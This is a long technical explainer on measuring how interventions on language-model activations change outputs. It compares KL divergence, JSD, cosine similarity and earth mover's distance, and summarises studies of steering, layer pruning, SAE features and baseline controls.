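
A researcher with one particular v doesn't need to build G, which is a large matrix. It is enough to run the model with 0.01v added, divide the logit changes by 0.01 and take half their variance under p. (In 16-bit precision, rounding could swamp changes that small.)

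Cosine has a small-change formula of the same kind. If v⊥ is the part of v perpendicular to the activation x, then

1 − cos(x, x + v) ≈ ½ ‖v⊥‖² / ‖x‖²

Both quantities grow with the square of the change but weight its direction differently. Cosine weights all directions perpendicular to x equally, while KL weights each direction according to G. The two would rank small perpendicular changes identically if G also weighted all those directions equally.

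In this approximation, moving the activation along a direction has no effect on the output distribution if later layers don't use that direction, like the fourth coordinate of the toy model, or if the move raises every logit by the same amount. It has almost no effect if it only changes the logits of tokens with very low probability. The effect is large when the move raises one plausible token relative to another, especially if later layers amplify the difference. Since G depends on both p and J, the effect of the same direction can vary greatly between prompts.

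### How unevenly real models respond

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 small, at 100 contexts for each of four layers. Each eigenvector of G is a direction in activation space, and a step of length 1 in that direction produces a KL divergence of approximately half the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalues were tens of millions of times the smallest. Based on the entropy of the eigenvalues, the model's sensitivity was spread over about 18 of the 768 directions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11.

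*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* used a different count and found medians between 23 and 47 directions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, or 0.7 to 1.2% of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues report 3 to 6 directions for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, but they calculated these figures within the 50 directions that their approximation kept, so the figures could not have exceeded 50.

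Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions responded equally to 47 directions and not at all to the rest. A random change vector would have about 1.1% of its squared length in those 47 directions, so its KL would be about 87 times smaller than that of an equally long vector entirely within them. If both vectors were perpendicular to the original activation, the cosine similarity between the original and changed activations at the intervention site would be the same for both.

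Directions that researchers use for steering tend to produce a larger KL divergence than random directions of the same length. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* defines the capacity of a direction as the square root of vᵀGv, where v has length 1. Differences between the mean activations of two sets of texts had 90% more capacity than random directions, and linear probes had 38% more. Since KL grows with the square of capacity, those figures correspond to roughly 3.6 and 1.9 times the KL of random directions at equal length.

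The most effective directions also vary with the context. For each of 50 concepts, the same paper calculated the direction that would most increase the probability of the concept's tokens in each of eight contexts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in two different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In most of the models, their cosine stayed below 0.2 in later layers too. Cosines therefore can't be reliably converted into KL values, even for a single model, layer and concept.

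### Steering by the cost at the output

If changes of equal length can have different predicted KLs, a researcher can look for the change that has the desired effect with the lowest predicted KL. Suppose that G has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that a change v raises the strength of some concept by v₁ + v₂. The shortest change that raises it by 0.2 is (0.1, 0.1), with a predicted KL of 0.05. The change (0.02, 0.18) raises it by the same amount with a predicted KL of only 0.018, although it is longer (0.181 instead of 0.141). KL and relative L2 therefore disagree about which change is smaller.

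In general, if q is the direction along which the concept's strength rises fastest, the Euclidean method adds a multiple of q, and the method that minimizes KL divergence for a given increase in strength adds a multiple of G⁻¹q. In practice G has eigenvalues at or near zero, so researchers add a small constant to its diagonal before inverting it.

Park and colleagues apply this at the final layer, where G is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. Their method, dual steering, takes many small steps and recalculates the covariance after each. In one test, they steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs to third-person verbs on a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering also reached the third-person verbs, but gave a lot of probability to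 unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way.

Across the other concepts tested, which included English to French and, in an image model, carrot to broccoli, dual steering also disturbed unrelated outputs less than Euclidean steering did. Sometimes Euclidean steering's KL was about as low, typically when the total probability of the tokens related to the concept stayed constant during steering. Even then, the ranking of the unrelated outputs could change considerably despite the low KL.

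FishBack, the method of Wang and colleagues, carries the same idea back to the intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer. They tested it on third-person, progressive and past-tense verb forms. Each method had to raise the share of probability on the target form to a set level, such as 0.7, and they then compared the forward KL among all other tokens. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's KL to FishBack's, with the share of cases in which FishBack had the lower KL:

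| Compared with | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same procedure without G (steps along q) | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| CAA, which adds a fixed vector | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd, which adds a fixed vector | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| Whichever of five baselines did best in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

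The first row is the most informative because its two methods differ only in geometry. The gain is modest for a matrix whose eigenvalues differ by factors of thousands or millions. One reason is that q already excludes every direction that has no effect on the later layers, so the Euclidean procedure takes no steps in those directions. Each comparison includes only cases in which both methods reached the target, which leaves 84 for ActAdd on Llama and 236 for the first row.

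The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those models, FishBack's gain over the procedure without G was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G being more even at that depth. That fits Qwen, but in Llama the ratio of the largest to the smallest retained eigenvalue barely changed between layer 16 (about 4,000), where FishBack still had an advantage, and layer 24 (about 3,900), where it did not. They also found that the gain at the deep layers depended strongly on how widely q was spread across eigenvectors. If q lies along a single eigenvector, both methods take the same step.

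*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* used the same matrix in a simpler way, confining linear probes to the most sensitive directions during training and then steering with them. The median steering score rose by between 17% and 118% depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe seems to lie partly along directions that help it detect a concept but have little effect on what the model does next.

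### Activation plateaus

The formula assumes that the slopes in J, taken at the clean activation, stay the same along the whole change, which is not true in early layers of GPT-2. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built on experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel. They moved activations at layer 1 of GPT-2 small in 100 steps of length 0.5. The activations had a typical length of about 56. After each step, they measured the L2 distance between the clean and perturbed residual streams after the last layer.

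That distance grew slowly at first, over a stretch called an activation plateau, and then rose sharply. The steepest rise came after 41 steps on average, at a length of about 21, when the push went towards another prompt's activation, and after 52 steps when it went towards a random point with realistic mean and covariance. Plateaus were also more pronounced around real activations than around random points or synthetic activations assembled from SAE features. Heimersheim and Mendel suggested that the model corrects small errors, which it would need to do if it stores more features than it has dimensions and they interfere with each other. This is still a hypothesis, but the shape of the curve matters for measuring interventions whatever its cause.

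The cosine at the site does not reflect the sharp rise. With the typical lengths and distances in this experiment, a push towards another real activation would lower the cosine to about 0.97 after 26 steps, 0.95 after 36 and 0.91 after 46. The Fisher approximation also fails to predict the rise. The slopes are small on the plateau, so the formula predicts little change at any strength, which is badly wrong once the push leaves the plateau. Researchers should therefore measure several strengths, because a weak effect at one small strength is little evidence about the effect at larger ones.

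Giglemiani and colleagues mainly report L2 distance because they found that plots of KL tend to obscure plateaus. A likely reason is that KL grows with the square of a small change, so its curve starts out flat even if the model has no plateau, whereas L2 distance rises in a straight line at first. To look for a plateau in KL values, a researcher can divide each value by the square of the steering strength. The result stays constant as long as the Fisher approximation holds and rises once the steering is strong enough to leave the plateau.

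*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* found close agreement between predicted and observed KL for 64 random directions at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier results. Those came from near the start of a small model, while this paper's main results come from 60% of the way through larger ones, and plateaus may be weaker at that depth. The strengths also vary by a factor of more than 400, so the predicted KL varies by a factor of about 180,000. Over that range, a prediction that is wrong by a factor of three can still look close.

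The formula may also remain useful for choosing a direction even when it no longer gives the right KL. Wang and colleagues checked this in a synthetic model where they could calculate the best direction exactly. Their typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the length at which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy, but the cosine between the formula's direction and the best one was still at least 0.997.

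### Layers that barely turn the vector

Removing a layer is a good test of cosine similarity because we can calculate the cosine right after the layer beforehand, from the clean run alone. Without the layer, the residual stream stays as it was before the layer. The cosine between the clean and intervened activations there is therefore the cosine between the layer's output and input in the clean run. Researchers who want to shrink a model use this cosine to guess which layers they can delete.

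*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the guess works. Its "cosine similarity score" is actually one minus the cosine, averaged over tokens and texts, so a low score means that the layer barely changes the vector's direction and its cosine is close to 1.

The paper first proves that a layer with a very low score can be indispensable. For any set of distinct labeled inputs and any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer that classifies every input correctly but gets every input wrong when one particular layer is removed. That layer has exactly the chosen score, and every other layer has a higher one. The proof requires later layers to amplify the small change that this layer makes, which the paper calls a snowball effect. It also requires some dimensions to be irrelevant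 to the prediction, so that the other layers can make large changes there and get higher scores without contributing anything. In terms of G, the indispensable layer writes in a direction that strongly affects the output, while the others write mostly in directions that don't affect it.

The proof shows that such transformers exist, but not how often real models resemble them. To find out, Hinostroza and colleagues removed 28 middle layers one at a time from each of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. If the score predicted this change perfectly, their correlation would be −1, because removing layers with higher scores should cause larger drops. The correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The score therefore accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation (the squares of the correlations).

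The score fails most clearly on OLMo's layer 16, which has one of the low scores even though removing it lowers accuracy by 66% on average and reduces the model to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The score also varies little between datasets, while the effect of removing a layer can vary a lot. Removing OLMo's layer 14 lowers accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and by about 1% on a programming one. Removing Mistral's layer 23 raises accuracy on the mathematics dataset by about 25%.

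Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is weak evidence against cosine, because even a fairly good ranking of 28 layers would often miss a layer's exact place, and a random ranking would miss it 96.4% of the time. The more informative result is that they counted the error as substantial in 53.6% of cases.

All of these comparisons use accuracy, not the size of the change in the output. If removing a layer changed the output distribution a lot without making the answers worse, a cosine score that indicated a large change would be correct but would count as wrong here. Correlating the same scores with KL would show how much of the mismatch arises inside the model and how much between the output distribution and the task.

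The choice of measure has affected a conclusion about how models work. Gromov and colleagues used cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove. They saw performance on reasoning tasks fall early and concluded that these tasks need more layers than factual tasks do. Hinostroza and colleagues instead chose which layers to remove from LLaMA-3-8B by how much accuracy the model lost on the task's training set without them. With 22% of its layers gone, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Part of the apparent need for more layers therefore came from using cosine similarity to choose which ones to remove.

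Cosine similarity does better when the researcher has no particular task in mind. Hinostroza and colleagues acknowledge that cosine-based pruning has produced strong results in that setting. Their own method did even better, but its results depended on the dataset used to select the layers. Cosine similarity also needs no labels, and a single clean run gives the value for every layer. It is a reasonable first filter for someone who wants a smaller general-purpose model and will test the result, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular layer does nothing on a particular task.

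### A small KL does not mean similar activations

The toy model's first intervention had a KL of zero and a cosine of 0.707, so outputs can match while activations differ even within one model. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for two separately trained models. Each model turns an input into a vector, takes its dot product with one unembedding vector per label, and applies softmax, as a language model does.

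If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues show that this relation need not hold, even approximately, when the probabilities are only nearly the same. For any positive KL, however small, there are two models whose average KL is below it and whose vectors are far from linearly related.

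Their construction also works in two dimensions. Suppose four labels have unembedding vectors of equal length pointing north, east, south and west. One input with the label north has a vector of length 1 pointing 10 degrees east of north. In a second model, east and south have swapped places, and the vectors of the inputs with those labels have moved with them. If the unembedding vectors have length 10, both models give north a probability of 0.9997 on this input. The second most likely label is east in the first model and south in the second, but the KL divergence is only 0.0035. At length 20 it is 0.000002. No linear map takes one model's input vectors to the other's, because it would have to fix the vectors of the north and west inputs, and a linear map of the plane that fixes both fixes every vector.

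The result depends on KL giving little weight to unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues also define a different distance, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, and prove that when this distance is small, the representations must be similar. They also found pairs of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations, so the problem also arises outside constructed examples.

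Only part of this applies to a single model under intervention. The clean and intervened runs use the same unembedding matrix, so the labels cannot swap places. If the two output distributions are identical, the normalised final vectors are identical too, provided that no direction raises all logits equally. This is stronger than the result for two models, which holds only up to a linear map. If the distributions are only close, the final vectors can still be far apart, for the same reason as with two models. When one token has nearly all the probability, the final vector can move a long way along directions that affect only the other tokens.

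An intervention in an earlier layer can change the activations at a token without changing the output distribution there. The change may be in directions that later layers ignore, as in the toy model, or in directions that matter only for later tokens. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* gives an example of the second kind with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". A steering vector for green had a 3.2 times larger estimated effect on the final probability of "green" when added at the word "green", seven positions earlier, than when added at the last position. A researcher who compared the two runs only at the word "green" would be measuring the prediction of the full stop that follows it, and could easily conclude that the vector had no effect.

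## Using divergences on activations and cosine similarity on outputs

KL divergence and JSD are defined for probability distributions, and an activation such as (2, −1, 0.5) is not one. An activation's entries can be negative, need not sum to 1, and don't represent mutually exclusive outcomes. To apply a divergence to activations, a researcher first has to decide what the outcomes are and where their probabilities come from. These choices vary widely between published studies, so two JSD values for "activations" may not be comparable.

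### The values of one neuron over many inputs

One option is to record the values of a single neuron (here, one entry of the activation vector) over many inputs. The researcher sorts the values into bins and divides each bin's count by the number of inputs, once for the clean runs and once for the intervened runs. This gives two probability distributions over the bins. The method assumes that the bins are sensible, and the result can depend heavily on them.

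Suppose a neuron has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four inputs, and an intervention adds 0.4 to each:

| Bins | Where the values fall | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1, starting at 0.5 | Each value stays in its bin | 0 |
| Width 1, starting at 0.2 | Each value moves up one bin | 0.173 |
| Width 0.25, starting at 0 | No bin holds values from both runs | 0.693 |

The same data give the lowest possible JSD, the highest possible JSD or a value in between, depending on how they are binned. JSD does not depend on how far apart the bins are, so a value that moves just across a bin edge counts as much as one that moves a long way.

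Real studies use far more inputs, but narrow bins still inflate the result. If two independent samples of N inputs come from the same source and their values occupy B bins, chance alone produces a JSD of about (B − 1)/(4N), provided most bins hold several values. With 2,000 occupied bins and 10,000 inputs per sample, this is about 0.05 nats.

Fitting a normal (Gaussian) distribution to each set of values avoids bins. KL then depends only on the two means and standard deviations:

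KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

If we fit one Gaussian to a neuron's clean values and another to its intervened values, an intervention that adds half a standard deviation to every value gives a KL of 0.125. This method assumes that both sets of values follow a bell curve, so it can miss changes in shape. If a neuron's clean values are all −1 or +1 in equal numbers, and its intervened values follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the fitted KL is 0. Gaussians also fit most SAE features poorly, because most of them are exactly zero on most inputs. Fitting one Gaussian to a whole activation vector with 4,096 dimensions requires estimating about 8.4 million variances and covariances. With fewer than 4,096 samples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, which the KL formula needs.

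In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) used distributions of single-neuron values to test whether SAE features separate concepts better than a model's own neurons do. They compared distributions between concepts, not between clean and intervened runs. In the AG News dataset, the concepts are four news topics, such as sports and business. For each neuron, they estimated one distribution per topic and computed the JSD of all four, which is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average of the four entropies. They then took the square root, scaled it to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the result over the neurons in the layer.

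On AG News, the score was 0.366 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, 0.650 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. SAEs also scored higher than neurons on the other four datasets and on a second model. A divergence suits this question because it compares how a neuron's values are spread over many inputs. But part of the gap between SAEs and neurons may come from how the score treats features that rarely fire. A neuron whose activity all belongs to one concept automatically scores 1, so a feature that fires on only three articles, all about sport, would count as perfectly separated. The paper's later experiments use a minimum firing rate, but the definition of the score doesn't include one. The chance inflation described above is also largest for features with few active inputs.

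Those later experiments tested whether separability predicts how precisely an intervention can erase a concept. Fereidouni and colleagues measured precision as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. Across models, SAEs and datasets, the correlation between precision and the separability score was 0.77 for methods that suppress activations selectively and 0.66 for setting whole neurons to zero.

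These correlations pool SAEs with ordinary neurons, which tend to score lower on both measures, so they are less useful for choosing between SAEs. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, the four Gemma SAEs rank in the same order by separability and by the average precision of the selective methods. On part-of-speech tagging, the SAE with the lowest separability (0.425) has the highest average precision (0.26), while the one with the highest separability (0.600) has an average precision of 0.21.

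### Counts of active SAE features

SAE features can also serve as the outcomes of a distribution. A researcher can count the tokens in a text at which each feature is active, then divide each count by the sum of all the counts. The resulting distribution ignores the order in which the features appeared. JSD also treats all features as unrelated, so replacing one feature with a near-duplicate changes JSD as much as replacing it with an entirely different one.

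Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used JSD over features to test whether they could change one concept without disturbing others. They trained SAEs with a penalty that pushes feature directions towards being perpendicular, inserted each SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. They then took 30 mathematical word problems and swapped the feature for one male first name with the feature for another, in 3,960 combinations. JSD compared the features used in the original answer with those used in the answer after the swap:

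| Penalty strength | Mean JSD | Share of the original answer's tokens preserved in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.222 | 0.763 |
| 0.000001 | 0.254 | 0.746 |
| 0.00001 | 0.235 | 0.730 |
| 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.773 |

The strongest penalty gave a slightly lower JSD than no penalty, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. But the two weaker penalties gave higher values than no penalty, and Miller and colleagues accept that these results allow no definite conclusion. Their behavioural evidence is clearer, because the inserted name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty.

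The size of the JSD is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify how it counts features. Twenty features are active at each token. If each counts once and a name occupies one token in 20, the name's feature accounts for 1 in 400 counts. Swapping only that feature would give a JSD of 0.0025 × ln 2, or 0.0017, so almost all of the reported 0.22 would come from other features. If the paper weights features by their activation, the inserted feature could contribute much more, because the experiment sets its activation to 200.

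The model generated a separate answer in each run, and about a quarter of the original answer's tokens had no match in the new answer, so part of the JSD reflects different text. Teacher forcing, which feeds both runs the same text, would remove this part, but that text would contain the wrong name for one of the runs.

### Attention weights and softmax

Attention weights need no conversion because they are already probabilities. At each token, an attention head applies softmax to its scores for the current and earlier positions, so the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. KL between a head's clean and intervened weights measures how much the intervention changed where the head attends. The weights on later positions are exactly zero in both runs, so the code must leave them out to avoid computing the logarithm of 0/0. A change in attention that produces a large KL may have little effect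 on the rest of the model, because a head can shift its attention between two positions that supply the same information.

Researchers can also apply softmax to an ordinary activation to obtain positive numbers that sum to 1. These numbers are not the probabilities of anything unless the model itself applies softmax there, and they depend on the axes in which the activation is written. Doubling the vector (1, 1) leaves its softmax at (0.5, 0.5), so KL is 0. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0), and doubling it gives a KL of 0.116. Massive activations also make the procedure useless, because an entry of 17,664 gets all of the probability and KL stays at 0 almost regardless of how the other entries change.

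A more defensible approach is to apply softmax to the scores from the logit lens, which gives a probability distribution over vocabulary tokens. This assumes that the unembedding matrix gives meaningful scores for activations from the middle of the model, although the model only applies it at the end.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, used this approach to predict whether steering would work. They steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters at layer 12 towards nine concepts, such as London and anger, and let the models continue the words "I think" for 30 tokens. They converted the activation before steering, the activation after steering and the steering vector itself into distributions p, p̂ and q, and calculated

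KL(p || q) − KL(p̂ || q)

A positive value means that steering brought the activation closer to the concept's distribution. In two hand-picked examples for Christianity, KL fell clearly in the more successful one but not in the other, although output entropy changed in nearly the same way in both.

This measure can fail even when steering pushes in the right direction. Suppose there are two tokens and the steering vector gives q = (0.73, 0.27). An unsteered activation with p = (0.5, 0.5) has a KL of 0.12 from q. If strong steering makes the first token almost certain, KL rises to 0.31 because p̂ is far more concentrated than q. q also depends on the steering vector's length. Under the paper's conversion, doubling the vector doubles its logits and changes q to (0.88, 0.12). This raises the unsteered activation's KL to 0.43, even though the concept's direction hasn't changed.

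To test the signals more broadly, Jafari and colleagues trained a model to predict a steering score, the product of concept strength and coherence as rated by another language model. It explained 47% of the variance in held-out scores from one rater and 54% from the other. However, its inputs included steering strength and output entropy as well as KL, so how much KL contributed is unclear. Refitting the model without the KL inputs would measure their contribution. Holding out whole concepts would also help, since q is fixed for each steering vector and KL values might partly identify the concept.

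Attention provided a simpler signal in the same study. The highest attention weight in the layer just after steering correlated with coherence at 0.71 or 0.72, depending on the rater. Later layers showed no comparable relationship.

### Moving far and looking unnatural

Cosine similarity and relative L2 distance measure how far one activation moved. They don't measure whether the intervened activations still resemble those the model produces by itself. If an intervention swaps the activations for two inputs, (0, 0) and (10, 0), each moves by 10, but the set of activations stays the same. Conversely, if the natural activations all lie on a line, a short push off the line can produce an activation that never occurs without intervention, even though its cosine similarity with the original stays near 1.

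The second question requires a comparison of two sets of activations. Earth mover's distance does this without bins. It pairs each activation in one set with an activation in the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and reports that average:

EMD = min over pairings of (1/N) Σ ‖h_i − ĥ_pair(i)‖

For the swap it is 0. For the neuron whose four values each rose by 0.4, it is 0.4, with no bins to choose.

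Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, applied it to three common interventions. The first added the difference between two mean activations at each layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The second replaced activations at layer 25 of the same model with SAE reconstructions. The third was Boundless DAS, a version of DAS, which learns which part of an activation to patch. Two samples of natural activations also differ, so the researchers measured the distance between two natural sets as a baseline. In all three cases, the intervened activations were further from the natural ones than the two natural sets were from each other.

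The study used an approximation from the GeomLoss software package with the exponent set to 2, which makes the cost half the squared distance. Its values are therefore not on the scale of the formula above, which matters to anyone repeating the calculation.

Geometry gives a reason to expect this result from patching. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that a box aligned with the axes is the only convex shape that contains every point made by combining its points' coordinates in this way.

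#### Right behaviour, wrong mechanism

An unnatural activation can produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. Its activation h has four entries and feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

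The network chooses class A if the outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1 and gives a total score of 0.25, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2 and gives a total score of 0.5. Natural activations for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units.

The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two class B activations switches both to class A, as intended. But the first activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and its score of 0.5 comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. The patched scores are 0.5 and 0.25, the same two values that natural class A activations produce, so no comparison of outputs, whether by KL, JSD or accuracy, could distinguish the patched activations from natural ones.

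Such an activation can also change behaviour in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patched activation gives class A in some contexts, but in others it gives an unrelated class C, which natural activations would not give there. A test restricted to the first kind of context would not detect this.

Unnatural activations can be harmless if the unusual part lies in directions that don't affect the output. But that part may still matter for a claim about the computation between the intervention and the output, so Grant and colleagues argue that the harm depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. Earth mover's distance alone isn't enough to judge the harm because, like cosine similarity, it treats all directions alike and can be dominated by a few dimensions.

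The study tried to reduce the problem by training DAS with an additional penalty on the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations that should represent the same thing. A small penalty lowered the earth mover's distance without making Boundless DAS less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

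The researchers applied what DAS had learned to classes left out of its training. Runs with a larger distance in training tended to have lower accuracy on these classes, and the distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy across 30 runs. This suggests the distance is worth monitoring, but the runs used different training objectives, which might have affected accuracy in other ways. The paper also acknowledges that a shorter distance does not guarantee that the model uses its normal mechanism.

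### Cosine similarity on probabilities and logits

A researcher can compute the cosine similarity of two output distributions, since both are vectors. But cosine effectively weights tokens by the square of their probability, so the most likely token tends to determine the result. Suppose the clean model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others. An intervention keeps the first token at 0.5 but replaces the 1,000 others with a different 1,000. Half of the probability has moved, and JSD is 0.347, half its maximum, but the cosine is 0.25/0.25025, or 0.999.

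The three changes to the Colosseum prediction show the same bias on a smaller scale:

| Change | Cosine of probabilities | JSD | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" loses 0.20 to "Italy" | 0.958 | 0.0357 | 0.20 |
| "the" practically disappears | 0.9998 | 0.0070 | 0.02 |
| "Paris" rises from almost nothing to 0.10 | 0.993 | 0.0360 | 0.10 |

The first and last changes have practically equal JSD, but the last looks minor under cosine because 0.10 squared is only 0.01. Taking the square root of every probability before computing the cosine removes the squaring. The result is Σ √(p_i q_i), a standard measure of overlap called the Bhattacharyya coefficient. In the example with 1,000 replaced tokens, it is 0.5.

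Cosine on logits has a different defect. It can change when a constant is added to every logit, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. In the earlier three-token example, an intervention changed the logits from (3, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0), with a forward KL of 0.318. The cosine of these vectors is 0.894. If both runs had logits 10 higher, the probabilities and KL would be the same, but the cosine would be 0.997. If an intervention only added 10 to every clean logit, the output probabilities would not change, yet the cosine between the runs would be 0.80.

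Subtracting each run's mean logit before computing the cosine solves this problem and gives 0.756 for the example, whatever the constant. Cosine still ignores the length of the logit vector, which affects how confident the model is. Doubling (3, 1, 0) to (6, 2, 0) raises the top probability from 0.84 to 0.98 and gives a forward KL of 0.205, but the cosine is 1 with or without centring. Cosine also weights every token's logit equally, so in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens the result mostly reflects tokens the model would almost never produce.

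There is a legitimate question about direction at the output, which is whether two interventions favour and suppress the same tokens. If a and b are their logit changes from the same clean run, a suitable measure is the correlation weighted by the clean probabilities:

Cov_p(a, b) / √( Var_p(a) Var_p(b) )

The weighted correlation ignores any constant added to every logit and gives little weight to unlikely tokens, and its variances are the same ones that give KL for small changes. If one intervention lowers the logit of "Rome" by 1 and raises that of "Paris" by 1, and another lowers "Rome" by 2, the ordinary cosine of their logit changes is 0.71, but the weighted correlation is 0.96. Both interventions mainly take probability away from "Rome", and they differ only in how they divide it between two much less likely tokens.

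## Baselines: judging whether a measured change is large

A KL divergence of 0.1 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Slight noise can produce that value when the text could continue in many ways, but reaching it requires a large change in the logits when the model is confident. A cosine similarity of 0.95 also needs a baseline, because the average cosine between unrelated inputs can be well above or well below 0.95, depending on the model and the vectors compared.

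Researchers therefore run a control, a second intervention that shares some properties of the first but lacks the property under study. If the real intervention changes the output much more than the control does, the shared properties can't explain the difference. The table lists the main controls, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat. In the table, x is the activation under study, and y, y₁ and y₂ are activations from unrelated inputs.

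| Control | Direction | What it shares with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random, with every direction equally likely | Length |
| Covariance-matched | Random, but varying as real activations do | Length and typical directions |
| Real difference | y − x | Length, real activations and partial removal of x |
| Real mixture | y₁ − y₂ | Length and real activations |
| Random decoder direction | Another feature of the same SAE | Length and the SAE's set of directions |
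| Output-matched | Any of these, rescaled | The size of the change in the output |

A useful first check is to run the intervention code with a change of zero. The KL divergence should be zero, and any larger value comes from rounding or a bug.

### Random directions of equal length

An isotropic control for a change vector Δ adds ‖Δ‖ g/‖g‖ to the activation, where g is a vector of d independent standard normal values. The control's length should match the real change at each token separately, because a change that is large at a few tokens and absent elsewhere may act differently from one that is moderate everywhere. If the real intervention adds the same direction at every token, as steering does, the control should also use one direction throughout, because independent random vectors at different tokens could partly cancel when later layers combine them.

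The Fisher matrix G shows what this control measures. A random vector of length L has on average a squared length of L²/d along each eigenvector, so for small L its expected KL is

L² tr(G) / (2d)

where tr(G) is the sum of the eigenvalues. This is the model's average sensitivity over all directions. Since a few directions account for most of a language model's sensitivity, nearly all of the random vector's length goes into directions that hardly matter. Beating the isotropic control shows that the intervention used its length better than chance, which is a low bar.

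### Directions that resemble real activations

Real activations vary far more along some directions than others. A covariance-matched control reproduces this by drawing random vectors with the same covariance matrix Σ as a large sample of activations. To draw one, the researcher finds a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, multiplies it by a vector g of independent standard normal entries, and rescales Ag to the required length.

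Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, ten of which hold 90% of the variance, and the output responds only to those ten, each with an eigenvalue of 1. An isotropic random vector of length 1 has, on average, a tenth of its squared length in those ten dimensions, so its expected KL is 0.05. A covariance-matched vector with an average squared length of 1 has 90% there, so its expected KL is 0.45. The covariance-matched control is harder to exceed here because the output depends on the high-variance dimensions. If the output depended on ten of the low-variance dimensions instead, the covariance-matched control would have an expected KL of only 0.006 and would be easier to exceed than the isotropic one.

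A normal distribution is still only a rough imitation of real activations, so some researchers move x towards y, an activation from another input. This has a side effect. If D is the distance between x and y, a step of length α gives

x + (α/D)(y − x) = (1 − α/D) x + (α/D) y

The step adds something new, but it also removes a share α/D of the original activation x. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two real activations are 81.6 apart on average, so a step of 40 would remove about half of x.

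Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that this makes the comparison unfair to any intervention that leaves x in place. They instead add to x a multiple of y₁ − y₂, the difference between two unrelated activations, and call this a mixture. If an activation is a constant plus a sum of features, as many interpretability researchers assume, the constant cancels and the mixture is a combination of features, some with negative strength. They also build a version from random activations whose covariance matches that of real ones.

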